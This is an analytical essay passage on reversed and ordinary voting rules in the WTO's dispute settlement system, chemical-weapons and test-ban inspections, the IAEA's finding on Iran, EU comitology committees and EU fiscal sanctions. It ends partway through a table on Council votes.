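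Governments bring fewer disputes than before. They started 39 in 2018, close to a record, and five in 2020. The number has since recovered a little, to 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, but concedes that people are right to worry about appeals that go "into the void".

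As evidence, the Director-General said in WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* that in the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports that nobody had appealed, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. That is clearly better than in 2021. But the losing parties in those five cases chose not to appeal, much as many losing parties under the GATT chose not to block reports. A complainant can no longer count on a report being adopted, which presumably affects what it can get in a settlement.

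### An appeal system without the United States

Some members have tried to give up the veto again among themselves. Article 25 of the text on disputes lets two governments agree to take a dispute to arbitration. In March 2020, the EU, China, Brazil, Canada, Australia and others announced that they would use it in place of the missing appeals, under what they call the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). If the loser of a dispute between two participants wants to appeal, three arbitrators hear the appeal. Their award binds the parties, who only have to notify it to the Dispute Settlement Body. Members do not vote to adopt or reject it, so no member can block it. Since the United States does not participate, it cannot stop the others from choosing arbitrators.

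The arrangement also responds to some American complaints. The arbitrators can set page limits and limit hearings to finish within 90 days, and they need the parties' agreement to take longer. In the first case, which the EU brought against Colombia over frozen fries, they issued a 39-page award within the deadline. This did not persuade the United States, which had said that the arrangement "incorporates and exacerbates some of the worst aspects" of the Appellate Body's practices.

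By March 2026, the arrangement covered 61 of the WTO's 166 members but had resolved only two appeals. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the main benefit is participants' promise not to appeal into the void against each other. This is plausible, since a government that knows its appeal will be heard has less reason to lodge a weak one. But the promise does not bind non-participants such as the United States, which can still prevent a binding ruling in a case brought by the EU by appealing. In late 2026, Okonjo-Iweala was still urging Indonesia to join.

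### Reform talks in late 2026

In June 2022, ministers set the end of 2024 as the deadline for repairing the dispute system. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, covers the talks that followed. The United States submitted a paper in July 2023 that contained no proposals. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat who coordinated the talks, produced a full draft text in February 2024. Reports that his government had dismissed him emerged a week later. A new coordinator made some progress that year, mainly on helping poorer countries use the system, but members missed the deadline, and as of the 2026 timeline nobody had reported any progress since.

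In September 2026, WTO members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history and their own earlier discussions, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). A session on 27 October covered other ways of settling disputes and whether to make panel reports final. Making them final would immediately end appeals "into the void", because no appeal would be available. It would also remove the right of appeal, the safeguard that members wanted in 1994 in exchange for automatic adoption. At the formal meeting on 27 October, the United States warned the chair not to summarise members' views from the informal sessions in any future report.

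At the meeting on 24 November, Colombia presented the proposal to fill the vacancies for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members. The United States refused again. It recalled 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 that it had listed the month before, and said it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while reform talks continued.

### Was the voting rule to blame?

The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn offered a general explanation in *The Transformation of World Trade* (2005), long before the crisis. He uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit", which here means getting out of an obligation, and "voice", which means having a say in what the obligation is. Exit was easy under the GATT because the losing party could block the report, but the WTO took away that option. Pauwelyn argues that the more tightly rules bind governments, the more say governments will demand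 over them, so stronger courts need more politics alongside them.

On this view, the crisis had structural causes. Under positive consensus, each government can block new rules but has almost no control over how a tribunal interprets existing ones. A government that had lost on zeroing could not block the ruling or get the treaty changed. The only effective veto it had left was over appointments.

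The other explanation is that the United States disliked losing. It objects mostly to rulings that limited its own protective tariffs. The EU, China and Canada also lost cases under the same voting rules, but they wanted to keep the Appellate Body. The United States still brings cases, and still appeals when that suits it. It also refused a compromise that addressed its procedural objections. That refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the draft kept the core of the appeal system and so did not give governments the real means of overturning a ruling that Pauwelyn's theory says they would want.

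Neither explanation accounts for the timing. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations had made most of the same complaints under the same rules without shutting the tribunal down. The first Trump administration shut it down, and the Biden administration kept it shut, which suggests that by then Trump's temperament was not the only cause.

Pauwelyn's theory seems to explain why the conflict ended up in appointments, while the list of disputed rulings better explains why the United States started it. A lower override threshold may not have helped. If members could have rejected a ruling by a three-quarters majority, some market economies might have joined the United States against the ruling on Chinese state-owned companies. On zeroing, however, the United States would have needed the votes of exporters who had gained from the ruling. To protect its tariffs reliably, it would have needed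 a veto of its own, which the other governments had negotiated away in 1994.

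## Who can stop an inspection once it has been requested?

WTO members adopted hundreds of trade rulings under negative consensus before the appeals system broke down. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a reversed vote that is almost as hard for opponents to win, but the vote has no track record. It applies only to challenge inspections, in which one member state asks international inspectors to search a site in another. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997.

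The inspected state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Convention, and only its Executive Council can call off the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

### Counting the votes

At least three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, must vote to stop a challenge inspection. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members do not vote to stop it.

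The requesting and inspected states cannot vote, but on a plain reading of Article IX, stopping an inspection still takes three-quarters of all 41 members. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members do not vote to stop it. A requesting state with a seat on the Council automatically counts as one of the 11, so the ban on voting does not disadvantage it. An inspected state with a seat also counts, because it loses the vote it could have cast to stop the inspection. If both states have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, and it proceeds if nine of them do not.

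Members may stop an inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, expects in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that opponents would therefore have to show that the request is abusive, whereas under an ordinary vote the requester would have to persuade members that its suspicion is justified. He concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. However, Article IX does not require anyone to check the members' reasons, so 31 governments that simply wanted to protect an ally could probably stop an inspection.

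The 12-hour limit makes it even harder to organise opposition. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through an invented case. In the scenario, the United States delivers its request at 7:45 on a Monday morning, and the Council meets at one in the afternoon, less than seven hours before the deadline. The opponents do not have enough votes to stop the inspection. Transport is a bigger obstacle, because the inspectors need to send 30 people and each flight has room for only ten.

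The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, uses the opposite rule. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by withholding their votes. The requesting and inspected states may join the discussion but not vote. If both are on the council, the 30 votes have to come from the other 49 members, and 20 holdouts are enough to block the inspection. The voting ban hurts only the requesting state, because not voting has the same effect as voting against.

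Suppose that about half of each council supports an inspection, a quarter opposes it and a quarter abstains. The chemical inspection goes ahead, because stopping it takes 31 votes and only about ten members vote against it. The nuclear one fails, with about 26 votes in favour instead of the 30 it needs.

After the test-ban council approves an inspection, the voting rule varies by step. The table compares the rules for these steps with the chemical weapons rule and with the IAEA's vote on non-compliance.

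| Decision | Votes needed | If the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it, within 12 hours | Goes ahead |
| Test ban: start an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve it, within 96 hours | No inspection |
| Test ban: continue after the inspectors' progress report | 26 of 51 to stop it, within 72 hours | Continues |
| Test ban: drill for evidence | 26 of 51 to approve it | No drilling |
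| Test ban: extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 of 51 to approve it | No extension |
| Test ban: end early, as the inspectors recommend | 34 of 51 to refuse, within 72 hours | Ends |
| IAEA: find a country in non-compliance | Majority of those voting | No finding |

The progress report is due within 25 days of the inspection's approval. After that, the inspection continues unless opponents gather 26 votes to end it. The more intrusive steps need a new majority vote in favour. If the inspectors themselves want to end the inspection, the default favours the inspected state, because the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the council votes to continue it.

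### Red lights and green lights

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection proceeds unless the council stops it, which negotiators call a "red light" procedure. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses a "green light" procedure, in which the council must approve an inspection before it can proceed.

The case for a red light was strong for chemical weapons. A plant that makes nerve agents can look much like one that makes pesticides. The OPCW's routine inspections cover only declared sites, and a government that is cheating will presumably do it elsewhere. A challenge inspection can cover any site, declared or not. In 1984, the United States proposed a draft treaty with inspections "anywhere, any time" and no right of refusal, but it later retreated after considering what foreign inspectors might see at its own military sites. The final treaty kept the right to inspect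 any site but gave the inspected government considerable control over how inspectors get access.

The United States wanted a "red light" rule for nuclear test inspections too, according to ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a disarmament research group's account of the negotiations. Under this rule, inspectors would go unless a majority of the council voted against the inspection. American negotiators argued that a debate would cause delays and politicking while evidence disappeared. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several developing countries worried more about political harassment and spying on their military sites. They wanted two-thirds or three-quarters of the council to approve each inspection.

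Australia suggested that the voting rule should depend on the evidence. If a request relied on the treaty's own monitoring stations, the inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council opposed it. If it relied only on a government's own intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve. Iran wanted to rule out national intelligence as a basis for requests, but would have let the first phase of an inspection proceed unless three-quarters voted against it. Under both plans, a later, more intrusive phase needed two-thirds in favour.

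Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, instead proposed a green light with a simple majority, or 26 votes. The United States said it could accept that, but China could not. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths, or 31 votes. In August 1996, after China made clear that it would not sign otherwise, the United States accepted 30.

China had also given up trying to stop governments from using their own satellites and intelligence to justify an inspection. It had objected because only a few countries can gather such evidence well. The United States insisted on allowing this evidence, partly because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might otherwise have told the Senate that nobody could verify the treaty. ACRONYM records that China accepted the chair's text on intelligence and then put its effort into the voting rule. The higher threshold limited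 what the United States could do with evidence that other members might be unable to check.

A green light may also have been tolerable for nuclear tests because the treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, which detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactivity. The treaty could deter some tests even if the council never approved an inspection, because every government would see the data. There is no comparable network for chemical weapons. The green light also adds little delay, since inspectors must arrive within six days of the request if the council approves it, but the requester can't be certain that it will.

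Nobody has been able to test this in practice because the treaty has not come into force. Several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

### What managed access gives the inspected state

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected government cannot veto an inspection, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see, a process called managed access.

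The government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can propose a different boundary from the one the requesting state has drawn around the site, and if the two sides cannot agree, the government's boundary becomes final. The government must still give the inspectors some access within the original boundary no later than 108 hours after they land, which gives it roughly five days to prepare from when it learns the location. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre band outside the final boundary.

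Inside the site, the government can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also make inspectors pick a limited number of buildings at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. The government may also cite its constitution's limits on searches. Asada reports that this provision came from the United States, whose Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches.

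Five days may not be enough time to remove the evidence. Asada cites Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, who argues that detection equipment can find traces of chemical agents in the vessels that produced them even after extensive cleaning. If he is right, whether inspectors can reach the right vessel matters more than whether they arrive a few days earlier.

Britain tested managed access at its own government facilities. John Walker of the Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access. This is encouraging, although the hosts of a practice inspection have little to hide from their own government. Trial inspections in various countries used teams of about ten people, but a large chemical complex might need several times as many. A real inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more, so a state that stalls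 can use up much of that time.

A government could also refuse an inspection, though this would break the Convention. The American law that implements the Convention, passed in 1998, lets the president deny any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security.

### The IAEA's vote on Iran

At the IAEA, the decisive vote comes after the inspectors report. On 31 May 2025, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board a report on nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to declare at three sites. On 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two of the 35 members did not vote. It was the Board's first such finding against Iran since 2005.

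The 19 votes in favor were 86% of those cast but only 54% of the Board. A threshold proportional to the test ban's 30 of 51 would have required 21 votes, so the finding would have failed. Under a reverse majority of all members, rejecting the finding would have taken 18 votes, and the opponents would have fallen short even if every government that abstained or stayed away had joined them.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's remaining inspectors left the country. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September. The vote probably did not cause the attack, since Israel had been preparing one for months, but Iranian officials accused Grossi of providing the pretext.

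Iran blamed the Director General, although he had only written the report and 19 governments had voted for the finding. Under a reverse-majority rule, his own conclusion would have become the finding, and most of those governments could have told Iran that they had done nothing. Such a rule might make findings easier to reach and the Director General's job considerably harder, but it would not have kept the inspectors in Iran.

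### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

Robert Mathews, another contributor to Thakur and Haru's book, writes that some people expected three or four inspection requests a year when negotiators finished the Convention in 1992. The United States and Cuba have both made accusations without requesting an inspection. The United States told the Convention's first review conference in 2003 that it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents, and it also named Sudan as a concern. Cuba has accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay.

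Asada offers several explanations, mostly from the American point of view. One is that inspectors might find nothing at a site where a country had broken the rules. The public would probably take this as proof of innocence, which would make sanctions or military action harder to justify. During the negotiations, the United States opposed giving the OPCW's political bodies the power to rule on whether a violation had occurred, and Asada reads this as a sign of the same worry. The requester also has to give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. And it may not want to harm its other dealings with the accused government.

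Retaliation is another fear. When the United States accused Iran at the 2003 conference, Iran responded by accusing the United States. An actual request for an inspection could lead to a counter-request to inspect an American military laboratory or chemical plant. The president would then have to choose between letting the inspectors in and breaking the treaty.

The voting rule probably makes this fear worse, because it protects a spiteful request about as well as a serious one. Greengarden argues in a 2020 student note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, that the Executive Council would block a retaliatory Syrian request as frivolous. But blocking it would take 31 votes, and the United States, as the inspected state, could not vote. Ten other members could therefore save the request by withholding their votes. If Russia, China and Iran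 were on the Council, Syria would need only seven more abstentions. The Convention's only specific penalty for abuse is that the Council can consider making the requester pay some of the cost. The test-ban council could go further and suspend an abusive requester's right to ask for inspections or to sit on the council.

Governments also disagree about when a challenge is appropriate. Many developing countries see it as a last resort, after the two sides have tried consultations. Britain has argued for regular use, because an unused threat loses its force. India replied that entering someone else's house should not be casual or routine. The text supports Britain's legal position, since governments "should, whenever possible" consult first, but without prejudice to their right to request an inspection. Still, the longer nobody uses the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look.

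### Investigating chemical attacks in Syria

Syria is the strongest counterexample to the view that governments haven't requested inspections simply because they lacked a good reason. It joined the Convention in September 2013, during its civil war. Greengarden cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98% of them to President Bashar al-Assad's government. Some took place before Syria joined, but many came afterward.

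The OPCW and its members used methods other than challenge inspections in Syria. In 2014, the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. No government had to file a formal challenge for this. The Convention has a separate procedure for investigating alleged use, but Greengarden notes that it depends on a request from the state under attack, and Assad was not going to request an investigation of his own government.

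In 2015, the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. After the team had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators. In January 2023, these investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the April 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, which killed 43 people.

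These investigations established a great deal about the attacks, but the Fact-Finding Mission went where the gas had fallen, while a challenge inspection could have gone where Syria made or stored it. In November 2016, the Executive Council ordered twice-yearly inspections of one suspected site, the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would arrive ten days later. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and let them in on 25 February, which gave it more than five weeks to move anything it wanted to hide. The inspectors did not see every area during that visit. A second inspection in November 2017 found nothing inconsistent with the Convention.

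In April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, firing 76 missiles at Barzah alone. Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to aim missiles at a building had enough to request an inspection of it. They also seem to have had enough support on the Executive Council to keep it from blocking an inspection. That required eleven members, and he lists twelve that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the strikes. The United States is one of the twelve. It could not have voted on its own request, but its missing vote would still have helped.

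There were good reasons to doubt that an inspection would have worked. After arriving in Syria, the Fact-Finding Mission took almost a week to get into Douma because of explosives and a hostile crowd. Syria might have refused to negotiate over access. Inspectors had already inspected Barzah twice, and a third clean report would have helped Assad. The three governments may have judged correctly that a challenge would fail. If so, they were worried about what would happen at the site and afterwards, and had little reason to worry that the Council would stop the inspection.

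### Does the rule deter, or do governments avoid it?

Asada and the British government both see deterrence as the main purpose of challenge inspections. On this view, the absence of requests could be a good sign, because a government that expects inspectors within days may decide not to build a secret plant. This may have happened somewhere, but nobody would know, because a weapons programme that never starts leaves no evidence.

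But deterrence cannot explain why governments that publicly accuse others of cheating do not request inspections, and it plainly failed to stop Syria. Avoidance explains both facts better, and it fits what governments did instead. In October 2021, 45 of them used the Convention's consultation procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with its own questions. The exchange settled little, but it gave Russia no grounds to demand an inspection of anyone's laboratories. Both explanations may be partly true, since a government could fear an inspection that its rivals are unwilling to request.

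The Executive Council has never had to vote on a challenge inspection, so there is no evidence that 11 members would hold firm under pressure from a large country, or that 31 would abuse their power to stop an inspection. The absence of votes also doesn't show that the red light has failed, since most of the obstacles to an inspection arise before or after the vote. The exception is that the rule protects retaliatory requests.

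The first obstacle is that a government has to accuse another by name. Britain foresaw this in 1989 and proposed an additional kind of inspection that any member could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries thought it too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors in their factories. South Africa suggested a similar kind of inspection in 2000, as a purely technical exercise.

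At the IAEA, the staff already decide when to ask for some inspections. In 1991, the agency discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in a complex that also contained sites its inspectors had been visiting. Its Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors wider access. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the country has told them, and the staff do not have to allege a violation.

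Asada doubts that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would agree to a similar protocol, because their chemical industries already put up with many routine inspections and would get nothing in return. He suggests that two friendly governments could set a precedent by arranging a challenge inspection over a minor technical question. The wording of Article IX is probably broad enough to allow this.

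## What happens when EU governments cannot agree for or against?

Governments have never used the reversed vote on challenge inspections, but EU governments routinely vote under a partly reversed rule in the comitology committees that oversee the European Commission. EU laws often let the Commission settle details, such as which weedkillers farmers may use or how high a duty on subsidised imports should be. The Commission drafts the measure, and national officials on one of these committees vote on it. There were 334 such committees in 2023.

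*Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2011) sets out the current rules. It replaced the older management and regulatory committees with a single "examination procedure", which applies to most measures of any importance. Lesser matters go through an advisory procedure, in which the committee's opinion does not bind the Commission.

### Three possible results

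Under the examination procedure, a committee needs a qualified majority (15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population) to give an opinion for or against a draft. The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority supports it and cannot adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission can usually choose whether to adopt the draft.

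A vote can fairly easily end in no opinion. Twenty governments could support a draft and still fall short if the other seven had more than 35% of the population. Abstentions and absences make this outcome more likely because they count toward neither side, while the percentages are always calculated from all 27 states and their whole population.

Before 2011, the Commission had to adopt its draft if the governments could not agree. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the new rules let it choose whether to adopt the draft, so that it could reconsider or amend it after hearing the governments' views.

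Article 5(4) lists three cases in which the Commission may not adopt a draft straight after a "no opinion" vote:

- The draft concerns taxation, financial services, the health or safety of humans, animals or plants, or definitive multilateral safeguards, which are limits on imports from all countries.
- The law that the draft implements rules it out.
- At least 14 of the 27 governments oppose the draft.

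The Commission then has two months to send an amended draft to the same committee, or one month to take the original to the appeal committee. The same governments sit on the appeal committee, but their ambassadors to the EU usually represent them instead of specialists. The appeal committee normally meets two to six weeks after the referral and has two months to give an opinion, by the same qualified majority.

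| Result of the vote | After the first committee | After the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | Commission must adopt | Commission must adopt |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt, but can amend or appeal | Commission may not adopt |
| No opinion | Commission may adopt, except in the three cases above | Commission may adopt, except for multilateral safeguards |

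So the exceptions mostly delay measures by a few months. If the appeal committee cannot agree either, the Commission may adopt a pesticide approval that it could not adopt after the first vote. Only multilateral safeguards need a qualified majority in favour at the appeal stage.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also act before the committee votes, if the law in question allows it. The measure then applies at once, normally for up to six months, and goes to the committee within 14 days. The Commission has to repeal it only if a qualified majority votes against it. Provisional duties on dumped or subsidised imports work this way.

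Silence can even count as support when the committees use a written procedure. The chair, who comes from the Commission, circulates the draft with a deadline, and any government that neither objects nor explicitly abstains by then counts as having agreed. A government that misses a meeting, by contrast, counts for neither side. In 2023, the committees used the written procedure 1,242 times and held 650 meetings. Any one government can normally end a written procedure by asking for a meeting.

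### The vote on Chinese electric cars

In October 2024, the committee voted on a Commission proposal to offset Chinese subsidies with extra duties on electric cars from China. Ten governments, with about 46% of the EU's population, reportedly voted in favour. Five, with about 23%, voted against, and 12, with about 31%, abstained.

Neither side had 15 states or 65% of the population, so the committee delivered no opinion. Ordinary trade duties are not among the subjects in Article 5(4). Under a special rule for such duties, the draft goes to the appeal committee if a simple majority of governments opposes it, but only five did, short of the 14 needed. The Commission could therefore adopt the duties without an appeal, and they took effect at the end of the month.

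Under an ordinary qualified-majority rule, the same votes would have defeated them. The Commission would have had to win over five of the 12 governments that abstained, together representing another 19% of the population.

The 12 governments that abstained could not have stopped the duties by voting no, because the ten in favour, with less than half the population, were enough to protect the proposal against all the others. If all 12 had joined the opposition, 17 governments would have been against, but with only about 54% of the population, so the result would still have been no opinion. The Commission would have had to consult the governments and go to the appeal committee, but if the votes there had been the same, it could have adopted the duties anyway.

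This change was deliberate. Until September 2012, the appeal committee voted on such duties by simple majority, so 17 opponents would have been enough to stop them. Under the regulation, the Commission must still pay particular attention to the governments' views on trade duties. Overriding 17 of them would have been just as legal as overriding five, but much harder politically.

### How often does this happen?

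Votes like this one are rare. The European Commission's annual report *Working of committees in 2023* (2024) lists 2,039 committee opinions, of which 31, or about 1.5%, were "no opinion" results. Only one opinion was negative. It concerned a draft on the labelling of two food ingredients, which the Commission withdrew. The figures for 2015 were similar, with 36 "no opinion" results and two negative opinions out of 1,726.

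Agreement on this scale comes partly from how dull most of the measures are and partly from bargaining before the vote. Members can suggest amendments, and the chair has to look for solutions with the widest possible support. As with the older committees, the small number of rejections is little indication of how much influence the governments have.

Disputed cases are concentrated in health and food safety, which accounted for 33 of the 35 drafts that the appeal committee voted on in 2022 and 2023. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows that the agriculture committees delivered 84 positive opinions in 2024 and failed to reach an opinion only twice. Neither case went to appeal.

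All 35 of those votes ended in no opinion. The Commission adopted all 22 drafts from 2023. Between 2011 and 2015, the appeal committee had confirmed the deadlock in 36 of 40 cases. This isn't surprising, since the same governments vote again under the same rule a few weeks later. Legislators had hoped that more senior representatives would find political compromises, but the ambassadors seem to have had much the same instructions as the specialists.

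### Genetically modified crops and glyphosate

A company needs authorisation to sell a genetically modified crop, or food or animal feed made from one, in the EU. When the Commission reviewed the system in 2017, governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against any of its draft authorisations. Each draft went to the appeal committee, which could not agree either, and the Commission then decided alone. In January of that year, governments voted on three applications on the same day and reached no opinion on any.

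The Commission could not avoid this by waiting, because an applicant has a right to a decision within a reasonable time. In a case under the pre-2011 rules, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by failing to pursue an authorisation after a "no opinion" vote. If the governments do nothing in these cases, the Commission has to act, so the reversion point is not quite "nothing happens".

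Glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, drew much more public attention to the problem. Its approval was about to expire in the summer of 2016, and governments could not reach a majority for or against an extension. The Commission extended the approval until the EU's chemicals agency had given its opinion, which was due by the end of 2017. In 2023, governments again failed to reach a qualified majority in either committee, and in November the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

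Opponents of glyphosate could fairly say that the Commission had approved it without a qualified majority in favor, and supporters could fairly reply that there was no qualified majority for a ban. Both statements are true after every "no opinion" vote, so the outcome depends on the default rule.

### Who takes the blame?

In September 2016, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained to the European Parliament that the Commission was forced to decide on glyphosate when governments could not, and said "that is not democracy". The Commission was asking for less room to decide, which is unusual for an executive and contrary to the models of committee voting, in which the Commission always wants more.

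The Commission attributed this to governments avoiding responsibility. An abstention makes a "no opinion" result more likely, which shifts the decision to the Commission. Questions and answers published by EUbusiness in 2017 described governments as having "failed to take responsibility" for glyphosate.

Governments can abstain to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. Suppose a government thinks a weedkiller is safe and its farmers want it, but most of its voters would like a ban. Voting in favour would annoy the voters, while voting against would annoy the farmers and might contribute to a ban the government doesn't want. If it abstains, the Commission will almost certainly approve the product, and the government can tell both groups that the Commission decided. Similarly, a government that wanted protection for European carmakers but feared Chinese retaliation could abstain on the duties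 on Chinese cars and leave the decision to the Commission.

Under an ordinary vote, a government that wanted the product approved would have to vote for it, because an abstention would count towards defeating the proposal. The reversed rule lets the government abstain and still get the approval, and abstaining becomes safer as the Commission becomes more predictable.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many abstentions come from such calculations, because the committees' rules of procedure keep each government's vote confidential. A government may also abstain because its coalition parties disagree and it has no position, or because it thinks the evidence is inconclusive. Even if every government votes, they can still split in a way that gives neither side a qualified majority.

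The Commission's case is weaker than Juncker made it sound. It has to decide on an application, but since 2011 a "no opinion" vote has not obliged it to approve. Under the regulation, in sensitive areas such as food safety and the environment, the Commission is to avoid, as far as possible, going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee that a measure is inappropriate. In practice, though, it would probably struggle to defend a refusal in court if its scientific advisers had found a product safe. Its difficulty therefore comes as much from the law on authorisations as from governments that abstain.

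### The attempt to change the rule

In February 2017, the Commission proposed four changes, all limited to what happens at or after the appeal stage:

- Only governments that vote for or against would count towards the qualified majority, as long as more than half of the member states vote.
- If the appeal committee reached no opinion, the chair could call a second meeting, with ministers.
- Each government's vote in the appeal committee would be public.
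- If there was still no opinion, the Commission could ask the EU Council for a non-binding view.

The first change would have had the largest direct effect on results. The electric-car vote never reached the appeal committee, but it shows how the new count would work. Only 15 governments voted for or against, so a qualified majority would have required at least nine of them, with at least 65% of those 15 countries' population. The ten supporters had about two-thirds of that population, so they would have formed a qualified majority, and the Commission would have been obliged to adopt the duties instead of being allowed to. The duties would have been the same, but the ten governments would have been responsible for them.

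The other 12 could still have abstained, so the new count would have moved responsibility from the Commission only to the governments that voted. It would also have made rejection easier. If 14 governments voted and the rest abstained, eight could have stopped a draft, provided they had 65% of the voters' combined population. A negative opinion now takes at least 15 governments.

Publishing the votes would have dealt more directly with governments that abstain and let the Commission take the blame, since abstaining protects them less when everyone can see it. Pötzsch, in *Comitology Reform 2017*, an assessment for the think tank cep, supported publication for this reason, and also supported the easier majority. He opposed the extra meeting of ministers because it would delay decisions unnecessarily. The appeal committee's record supports him, since that committee was also an attempt to solve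 the problem by sending more senior people.

The Commission has been less willing to be open when others ask for it. It refused a request for documents showing how individual governments had voted in a committee. In June 2023, the General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission appealed. Its position does not strictly contradict its own proposal, which covered only the appeal committee, but the two are awkward to defend together.

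The reform needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council. Parliament backed an amended version by 429 votes to 85, with 182 abstentions, as Parltrack records, and settled its negotiating position in December 2020. The talks produced no agreement, and in its report on 2023 the Commission said that the two institutions' positions remained far apart. The Council's members are the same governments that the reform was meant to expose, which probably made agreement harder.

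The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), an annex to its work programme, lists the proposal among those the Commission planned to withdraw within six months, on the grounds that it was blocked and further progress was unlikely. The same list includes a 2015 proposal that would have let each country ban genetically modified food and feed on its own territory.

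## Did a reversed vote make EU fiscal sanctions automatic?

The EU has also reversed the voting rule for punishing member governments. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. By 2003, France and Germany were over the limit. The Commission asked the Council to find that they had done too little to reduce their deficits and to order cuts, the last step before sanctions. The Council voted on 25 November. Each decision needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the accused government, but France could vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's. Neither case reached two-thirds, and the Council adopted conclusions that put both on hold.

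The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the conclusions because the Council had not followed the procedure in the rules. But the Court would not review the Council's failure to adopt the decisions that the Commission wanted, since a vote that falls short produces no decision to annul. Governments with slightly more than a third of the votes could therefore end a case by withholding their support.

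### What the 2011 regulation reversed

In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU passed six laws on budgets and economic policy, known as the six-pack. One of them, *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2011), reversed the vote on three sanctions, each worth 0.2% of GDP. The first is an interest-bearing deposit for a euro country that strays from its agreed budget path and ignores a warning. If the Council then finds that the country has an excessive deficit, the deposit stops earning interest. If the country still does not act, the deposit becomes a fine. The Commission can also start at the second stage if the breach is particularly serious, and a country that has lodged no deposit can still be fined.

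All three sanctions stand unless a qualified majority rejects them within 10 days. Only euro governments vote, and the accused government is excluded. If the Commission recommended fining France, then Germany, the Netherlands and Austria could by themselves block a vote to reject the fine, because together they have more than 35% of the population of the countries voting.

However, the regulation reversed only the votes on sanctions. The earlier findings come from the EU treaty, which requires an ordinary qualified majority.

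| Decision | Vote in the Council | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Find an excessive deficit | Qualified majority in favour | No finding |
| Find that the government has not taken effective action | Qualified majority in favour | No finding, so no fine |
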